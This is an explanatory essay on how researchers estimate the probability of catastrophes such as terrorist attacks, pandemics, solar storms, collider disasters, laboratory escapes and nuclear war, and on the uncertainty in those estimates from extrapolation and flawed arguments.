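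Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for 2012 to 2021. If the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 was 46% under the power law and 19% under the log-normal. A single decade can test this forecast only weakly, because ten years without such an attack would favour the log-normal over the power law by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

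titotal extends the power law from attacks of this size to one that kills the whole human race, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take the number very seriously.

He does not list his inputs, but Clauset and Woodard's figures reproduce the result. If there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year and 8.3% of them kill at least ten people, there would be 8,300 attacks of at least that size in 50 years. With an exponent of 2.4, each of these has about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of killing eight billion people. Multiplying that chance by 8,300 gives roughly 3 in a billion.

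One reason to distrust this number is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. Clauset and Woodard extended their curve to an attack about five and a half times as deadly as the largest one left in their data. Extinction would require an attack almost three million times as deadly as 9/11. titotal points out that such patterns often hold over some range and then fail. He says that if the true line bent down very slightly, the probability could be a thousandth as large or even smaller. The existing data cannot rule out such a bend, because the power law and the log-normal differ by less than a factor of three at the size of 9/11.

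The exponent also moved between about 1.5 and 3 over the period, according to titotal. The table uses the same 8,300 attacks throughout and changes only the exponent.

| Exponent | Chance that an attack kills eight billion people within 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 45 million |
| 2.4 | 1 in 350 million |
| 2.5 | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| 3.0 | 1 in 77 trillion |

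Even within the margin of ±0.1 that Clauset and Woodard give for their exponent, the estimate varies by a factor of 60.

Some of this instability comes from the records rather than from terrorism itself. Clauset and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each two-year period and found exponents of around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. They suspect the exponent rose because the database began to include many more domestic attacks, which tend to be smaller. Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 2.91 using another database, which defines terrorism more broadly. But knowing why the exponents differ does not show which would apply to an attack that could kill everybody.

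In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentators, Clauset and Woodard call the smoothness of the worldwide pattern a puzzle, given how much each attack depends on local circumstances. They take this smoothness as a sign that small events can reveal the probability of large ones. That may well be true for attacks somewhat larger than those on record. But nobody knows what produces the pattern, so we can't say at what size it should stop holding.

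### Which events to count

Fitting a curve also raises the reference class problem, because someone has to decide which events belong on it.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats the difficulty of choosing comparable past cases as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the past data used, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify. The essay quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could count the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

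The terrorism data raise the same problem. An attack with guns or truck bombs could hardly kill everyone, but a pathogen might, so the relevant attacks may be the chemical and biological ones. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19 of these. Counting both injuries and deaths, they found an exponent of 1.5, plus or minus 0.2, but the casualty figure for the largest of the 19 attacks was wrong. The 13,000 other attacks can add to this evidence only if one assumes that biological attacks follow the same pattern as bombings.

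The estimate also depends on where the curve starts. For attacks in economically developed countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the 40 years when they fitted the curve to nearly all the deadly attacks, and 22.5% when they used only those with at least ten deaths.

There is no obvious reference class for AI. The essay lists three that people have tried: animal extinctions, past economic transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused many deaths. It argues that none of them helps answer the most important questions, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. titotal considers counting deaths caused by AI, as one counts deaths from terrorism. There have been too few for a reliable trend, and he expects that a curve fitted to them would give a very low chance of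 extinction. That estimate would apply to current AI systems, but people worry mainly about future ones.

### Pandemics and solar storms

The record of pandemics is longer than that of terrorism, but the conditions that produced it have changed more. Beard and colleagues describe David Manheim's analysis of estimates of the risk from natural pandemics. Manheim concluded that the link between past outbreaks and present risk is very uncertain, partly because of observation selection effects. He also thought the true risk might be higher than the record implies, because people now travel worldwide, live in crowded megacities and keep animals in factory farms.

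Researchers also have to choose a curve for the extrapolation, and the choice can change the estimate enormously. Beard and colleagues report that Bagus assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism. Suppose, as an invented example, that one pandemic in ten kills at least ten million people. An exponential distribution and a power law with an exponent of 2 can both match that figure exactly, but the chance that a pandemic kills at least 100 million people is 1 in 10 billion under the exponential and 1 in 100 under the power law.

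A long record of moderate pandemics could rule out one of these curves for pandemics of that size. It could not show that the remaining curve continues to the point where a disease kills everyone, because a disease that spreads through a whole population may run out of people to infect or provoke a much stronger response.

The probability of an extreme solar storm should be easier to estimate, because human behaviour does not affect the Sun. The usual benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, a geomagnetic storm that disrupted telegraph networks. Riley estimated the chance of another by assuming that the sizes of solar events follow a power law. Love compared Riley's estimate with his own and, as Beard and colleagues report, concluded only that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

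A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a 170-year record contains exactly one storm of this size. If storms arrive at random at a constant average rate, the standard 90% interval for the chance of another in the next ten years runs from 0.3% to 24%. Adding smaller storms to the analysis narrows the interval, but the narrower interval is reliable only if the curve that connects them to the large ones is accurate.

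Researchers can also disagree about what the record contains. Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is widely cited in work on existential risk, but Beard and colleagues note that many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Estimates vary because the geological evidence is open to interpretation, and Decker's is higher than most.

### Near misses

A record with no disasters may still contain near misses. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's proposal to include them in estimates of rare risks.

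Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years on average. Someone who estimated this probability by counting the hits in a century of records could not get the right answer, because the count is a whole number and the average is 0.4 hits a century. The chance of a century with no hits is 0.996^100, or about 67%, and the person might then conclude that the risk was zero. One hit would give an estimate of 0.01 a year, which is two and a half times too high.

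An asteroid that crosses Earth's neighbourhood at random is about 100 times as likely to pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as to hit it, because a circle ten times as wide has 100 times the area. (Earth's gravity pulls in some extra asteroids, which changes the ratio somewhat.) An impact rate of 0.004 a year therefore implies about 40 such passes in a century. Even if astronomers saw no impacts in that time, they could count the passes and divide by 100 to estimate the number of impacts to expect per century, and they would typically come within about 16% of the true rate.

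Counts of impacts alone can be misleading. In 2024 astronomers discovered four small asteroids that were about to hit Earth, and in 2025 they discovered none. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* attributes the drop to small-number statistics, not a change in the impact rate. Two of the three closest near misses ever detected also occurred in 2025, both within 500 kilometres of Earth's surface.

For asteroids, the factor of 100 comes from geometry. Woo also cites near misses in shipping, aviation and terrorism, and other scholars have used them to estimate the risk of nuclear war, but in these cases nobody can calculate the factor from the size of a target. A handful of crises like that of 1962 implies a high risk if one in three would lead to nuclear war, but a much lower risk if only one in a hundred would. Near misses therefore improve the estimate only as far as people can judge how close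 each one came to disaster.

### From a large disaster to extinction

Even a perfect record of a hazard would give only its frequency. As in the earlier example of nuclear war, one still has to multiply that frequency by the chance that the harm is severe enough, which for extinction means that nobody survives. If people might prevent the event, one also has to multiply by the chance that they fail.

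titotal points out that scientists can make a good estimate of how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs comes towards Earth, but have no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect it. They do have one encouraging experiment. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and changed its path. But space officials say that there is currently no way to deflect the thousands of untracked asteroids that could destroy a city, according to The Washington Times.

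Uncertainty about survival can be so large that learning more about the hazard barely narrows the estimate of extinction risk. Suppose that astronomers know the rate of a certain kind of impact to within a factor of two, but informed people's estimates of the chance that nobody would survive one range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Their estimates of extinction risk could then differ by a factor of 1,000. Even if astronomers knew the rate exactly, the estimates could still differ by a factor of 500.

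Curves fitted directly to death tolls, such as the one for terrorism, include extinction as a point on the curve, so they imply an answer to this problem without stating it. That answer is implausible. With an exponent of 2.4, an attack that kills at least half of humanity has a 38% chance of killing everyone, and an attack that kills at least 99% has a chance of nearly 99%. Under this formula, the last 80 million people are no harder to kill than any others. But they would probably include people who lived in the most remote places, had stored the most food or were immune to the disease, and by then they would know of the danger.

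Death tolls also depend on more than the force of the original event. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a breakdown of the systems that spread the damage around the world, and a failure to limit it. The death toll from an eruption of a given size could vary widely with how much food was in storage and whether countries kept trading. Geologists can date eruptions from thousands of years ago, but those struck societies that did not depend on worldwide trade, so their death tolls are a poor guide to what the same eruption would do now.

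For existential catastrophes other than extinction, the extrapolation leaves out recovery. A disaster that killed half of humanity would fall at the same point on the curve whether or not the survivors ever rebuilt.

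## Calculations from theory, and the chance that the argument is wrong

A new kind of experiment has no record of smaller disasters to extrapolate from. Before physicists started up two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists who reviewed the danger relied on theory and astronomical observations, and some of the probabilities they published were extremely small.

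### What people feared

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters. One was that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. Another involved empty space, which physicists call the vacuum. If the vacuum is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower one, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

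The reviewers paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, because nuclei have a positive charge. If it then became negative again, it could go on absorbing nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

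This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to come to rest, their stable form had a negative charge, and a collision could make one. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these unlikely. One of their models, based on how particles clumped together in earlier experiments, implied about one dangerous strangelet in 10^46 collisions. They expected about 2 × 10^11 collisions in RHIC's ten years, so the chance of making even one was about 2 × 10^−35.

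### Evidence from cosmic rays

The reviewers also had evidence that depends less on theories about strangelets. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years.

The comparison is simple for vacuum decay because it would spread in the same way wherever it began. About 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's planned collisions by that number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

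*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) made a similar comparison for the LHC. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, whereas each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10^17 collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10^31 times across the visible universe.

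The comparison between cosmic rays and colliders is complicated for strangelets and black holes because the two kinds of collision would produce them at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products tend to keep moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a new object may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it stopped, but a slow one might survive and start absorbing nuclei. The Moon's survival might therefore not be evidence that slow strangelets are harmless.

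Dar and colleagues treated head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space as a natural version of a collider. A slow strangelet from such a collision would stay in its galaxy and end up in a star-forming gas cloud. It would later consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. If p is the chance that one RHIC-type collision makes a dangerous strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × p such strangelets on average.

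A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 50%, so p must be below 10^−19. Multiplying this by the 2 × 10^11 collisions over RHIC's ten years gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−8, or 1 in 50 million.

This bound still requires assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has seen. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It could then survive long enough to start growing in a laboratory, but strangelets made in space would decay before they reached a star, so the supernova rate would give no bound. Bounds from the Moon's survival range from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on which collisions are assumed to make strangelets, and under the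 most pessimistic assumptions the Moon's survival gives no bound either.

Jaffe and colleagues concede that there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They rely mainly on theory, and add that the assumptions under which the empirical bounds fail do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, described further gaps in the bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but he also says that these gaps do not affect the theoretical arguments.

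### Kent's objections to the bound

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that they had misread their result. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, running RHIC for 500 million years would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which implies about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

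The Moon bounds are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent explains that they correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's history. At that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is evidence against a risk at the bound with a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 to one. Under the ten-to-one standard used earlier for human survival, each bound would be 2.3 times higher.

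Kent's main objection concerns the stakes. Because a collider disaster would kill everyone, even a risk of 1 in 50 million, about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, means 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The Moon bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. Kent treats these figures as upper limits, not as estimates of how many people RHIC would kill on average. He argues that a bound is reassuring on its own only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high, and he doubts that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

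Kent compares this with British policy on nuclear waste, which requires operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below 1 in a million a year. The accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling that standard up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year for a global catastrophe. If future generations count as well, and humanity could last another billion years, his limit falls to about 10^−22.

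Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser limit, the "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is, a risk of roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He gives more weight to the argument that research has benefits, but points out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible.

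His own limits raise a different difficulty. Showing that an experiment meets a limit of 10^−22 requires an argument, and the chance that someone has made a mistake in the argument is far higher than 10^−22.

### Allowing for a mistake

Twelve years before *The Precipice*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to take such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The probability that people need is

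P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The formula gives

(one in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the reported risk were exactly zero, the answer would still be one in a million.

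Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation.

- **Theory** is the general account of how the world works. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.
- **A model** applies a theory to a particular case. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
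- **Calculation** covers arithmetic, units and computer code. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

An argument is sound only if all three parts hold up, so

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

The theory and the model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's laws, for example, are good enough for many problems even though physicists have more accurate theories.

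Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail by looking at error rates in other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake could kill the patient. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

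Small error rates add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. That chance is 150,000 times the bound of 1 in 50 million.

These rates are a rough guide at best, because they come from medical papers and drug charts rather than physics reviews, and because a mistake need not affect the conclusion. Kent's paper originally gave the weakest Moon bound as twice its correct value because he had copied it incorrectly, but his argument would have been the same with either figure. On the other hand, retractions probably understate the problem, because a serious flaw can go unnoticed.

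Ord and colleagues' example from collider safety is also open to dispute. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the reviewers had ignored an observation selection effect. They recalculated the risk, corrected for the effect, and still found it to be below 10^−12 a year. If Thomas is right that survivors need no such correction, the reviewers' omission was not a flaw.

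### The number without data

The error rates help estimate P(not A), but the formula also includes P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, for which there is nothing to count. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part to estimate, and the value of 1 in 1,000 in their example is only an illustration. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

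| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A reader who chooses the first row gets a risk 500,000 times that of a reader who chooses the last, even though both accept the same report and the same error rate, so the correction is a reader's degree of belief.

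One way to think about P(X|not A) is to ask what risk a well-informed person would have assigned without the report. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The experiment is then acceptable only if the risk given a flaw is below about 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. But most flaws in a safety argument would not mean that the collider produces a dangerous particle. A strangelet disaster would still require all four conditions to hold, so a figure well below 0.15% seems reasonable, though nobody can calculate it.

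Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong can raise or lower an estimate. The overall probability is a weighted average of the reported risk and the risk if the argument is flawed, so it lies between them. An extremely low reported risk will usually rise, because almost any other value would be higher, and an extremely high one will usually fall. If an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 99.9999%, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 50% if it is flawed, the overall probability is 99.95%. Under the same assumptions, a reported risk of 10% barely changes.

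Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million. This reply supports the general point that reports of tiny risks are overconfident, but its one-in-a-million figure comes from the same unsupported guess.

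Running a collider safely hardly tests these numbers, just as surviving a century hardly tests small estimates of extinction risk. Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes a calculation by the chaos theorist Otto Rössler in which a black hole from the LHC might take slightly more than five years to destroy the Earth.

But experiments can test parts of the argument. Ellis and colleagues found that particle production at RHIC agreed well with a simple model based on temperature and density. The same model implies that the LHC would make strangelets at a lower rate than RHIC, if it could make them at all. Such results make a flaw in the argument less likely, but they do not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

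### Several arguments for the same conclusion

A safety argument can fail when the theory behind it changes, as happened in the debate over black holes. In 1999 Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, gave theoretical reasons why existing accelerators could not make black holes. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and one physicist suggested that the LHC could produce a black hole every second.

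Johnson traces how the safety case for the LHC changed. A 2003 CERN study accepted that the LHC might make black holes but argued that they would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has observed. In 2004 Unruh and Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be really weird for them not to evaporate. CERN still needed a stronger argument, and in 2008 Giddings and Mangano produced one that allowed for black holes that never evaporate.

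Physicists had to replace or reinforce their safety arguments twice in nine years, which a critic could take as evidence that such arguments are unreliable. But each time, the physicists found other evidence for the same conclusion. A safety argument can fail without changing the actual danger, which is a reason to keep P(X|not A) well below one half.

Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 argument because each of its three parts covers the possible failure of the one before. Black holes should evaporate. If they do not, most should carry an electric charge, so the Earth would long ago have stopped those that cosmic rays produce, and it shows no visible harm. If they are stable and neutral, they could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long before they reached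 the ages we observe.

A second argument adds less protection if it could fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 2,000, so adding the second argument only halves the risk of having no sound argument.

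Kent warns that the theoretical and empirical arguments about strangelets overlap in this way, because the bounds from the Moon and stars also depend on theory. For black holes, a connection between two arguments may help. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation. New physics that stopped a black hole from evaporating would probably also keep it charged, so if the first argument failed, the second would be more likely to hold.

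### When tiny probabilities decide

Even with several arguments, some chance of error remains, and multiplying it by billions of lives can make almost anything look dangerous. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not cover strangelets, which have a proposed mechanism. Someone still has to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before people act on it.

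Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, returns to this problem. He still holds that people must weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. Counting future generations, he now puts the expected loss allowed by one collider bound at very roughly 10^13 lives. (He uses a bound of 2 × 10^−5, twice the figure in his corrected earlier paper.)

But he also warns of "Pascal's mugging", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for how hypotheses with minuscule probabilities and enormous stakes can dominate a decision. Before such a calculation influences anyone, Kent wants at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as large or larger. Without that search, people might devote all their resources to the first frightening possibility someone mentions.

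By this standard, the figure of 120 expected deaths at RHIC is not a sufficient reason to stop the experiment, because it comes from an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, and the evidence gives no lower bound above zero. The upper bound is still not reassuring, so anyone deciding whether to run the collider has to rely on how much they trust the theory.

Kent's own proposal faces the same test. He thinks that physics beyond quantum theory might lead to much more powerful computers, and that people should try to discover such physics before AI takes over research. He gives each of two medium-term routes to such computers a credence of 1%. He argues that even credences a thousand times smaller would justify the research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging requires discounting the stakes heavily. These figures are his present judgment, and he has no record of comparable discoveries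 from which to calculate them.

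## Multiplying the steps that lead to catastrophe

A strangelet disaster required four conditions to hold, and physicists could consider them separately even though nobody had ever seen a strangelet. Researchers divide up pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophes in the same way. They write the catastrophe as a sequence of steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. This method is decomposition. For three steps, the formula is

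P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that a worker at a laboratory catches the virus studied there, and a 1 in 10 chance that such an infection starts an epidemic. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that the laboratory starts an epidemic this way. Even if no laboratory of this kind has ever started an epidemic, some have had infections, so at least the first number can be estimated from records.

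The formula is a rule of probability and always holds, but the estimate can still be badly wrong because somebody has to choose the steps and assign a probability to each.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A chain of steps covers one route to a catastrophe. Engineers combine several routes in a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. They multiply the probabilities of causes that have to occur together. If any one cause is enough, the chance of the event is one minus the chance that none occurs. For three independent causes with a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

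A simple fault tree treats the causes as independent, an assumption that a Bayesian network does not need. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, and a table of each event's probability under every combination of its causes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory treats and quarantines workers exposed to a virus, and that each measure fails after 10% of exposures. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But neither measure can work if nobody notices the exposure. If 9% of exposures go unnoticed, and each measure fails after about 1% of the others, each still fails about 10% of the time, but both now fail about 9% of the time. Analysts can also use the network to update on new evidence. If they learn that the treatment failed, they should raise the chance that the quarantine failed from 10% to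 about 90%.

### The dispute over laboratory escapes

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the chance that such work on influenza would cause a pandemic. They divided the path to a pandemic into two steps, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and the infection then spreads around the world.

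They found four laboratory infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens in the United States, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They took the chance that an infection would spread globally, 5% to 60%, from published models. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of global spread per laboratory-year. The same calculation with records from a US research institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gives 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

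They estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, although the inputs they list multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Even the highest toll would be a global catastrophe, not extinction.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam does this kind of research, used the same two steps and reached a very different answer. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that his facility, with ten staff, would cause an infection that spreads to others far less often than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, and Beard and colleagues cite them as evidence that a clear method is not necessarily objective.

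The table compares Fouchier's inputs with the 0.2% per laboratory-year and 5–60% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so he uses "fewer than one" |
| Counts ten staff | 3.4 | The laboratories in the record had 34 people each on average |
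| Better containment, equipment and training | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness in studies |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies of vaccines and drugs |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, based partly on ferret experiments |

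Together these changes reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million, which is the whole gap between the two estimates. The changes to the chance of infection account for a factor of 2,000, and the changes to the chance of spread account for a factor of 20,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed most of these inputs in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 680 (three divided by the number of years), rather than 1 in 2,044. Even at a rate of 1 in 680, there would be a 5% chance of recording no infections. They called the factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary. They also thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker at most five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

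Fouchier may also have counted the same protection twice in some of his reductions. Many workers in the recorded laboratories were vaccinated or received prompt treatment, so the 0.2% infection rate already partly reflects those measures.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's most important objection is that one mistake can bypass several safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Workers who handle such material elsewhere may have no vaccine or drugs, and no reason to quarantine. In Fouchier's estimate, containment, vaccination, drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine together cut the risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. If even one accident in a hundred bypassed all of these safeguards, they could cut the risk by at most a factor of 100.

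Fouchier has good reason to adjust the general record, because his laboratory uses sealed cabinets and other precautions that ordinary laboratories of the same safety level lack. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that these precautions justify a somewhat lower estimate, and they list reasons why their own could be too high. But nobody has measured how much protection each precaution gives, and the evidence comes nowhere near supporting an adjustment by a factor of 40 million.

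A later assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific put the risk of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year across the United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. If each facility carried the highest risk in Fouchier's range, it would take more than 600,000 facilities like his to reach even the lower figure.

Better data could narrow the disagreement here, unlike with extinction. Researchers don't have to wait for a pandemic to count how often workers become infected and how often exposures go unnoticed. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm carried out the Gryphon assessment, called for more basic research of this kind.

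### Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

In 2008 the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explains it in a handout for his students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and divided the path to such a war into four steps.

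1. **Something happens that could cause a crisis.** Hellman counted three such events in 50 years, or 6% a year. They were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba, and American plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe.
2. **A crisis follows.** This happened once in three cases, so he used one third.
3. **Someone uses a nuclear weapon.** He used 10% to 50%.
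4. **Full-scale nuclear war follows.**

Hellman compares the resulting risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a less than 0.0001% chance of failing catastrophically in a given year. That comes to roughly 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which implies that he also gave the final step a probability of 10% to 50%.

The first two steps rest on a single piece of evidence, because the number of possible triggers cancels out. Three triggers in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three triggers, equals one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. Hellman would have reached the same result if he had counted ten triggers. As with the single solar storm, a rate estimated from one crisis is very uncertain, and the standard 90% interval runs from 0.1% to 9.5% a year.

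There is no comparable record for the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis, so Hellman relied on estimates from people who took part in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman gave Bundy's estimate little weight, partly because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. This is a good reason to choose a figure above 1%, but it does not show how much higher the figure should be. Using Bundy's estimate instead of 10% would lower the bottom of Hellman's range tenfold.

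Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. This holds only if his numbers for Cuba are not too high. The risk also varies greatly over time. In a later chapter, Hellman suggests that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence.

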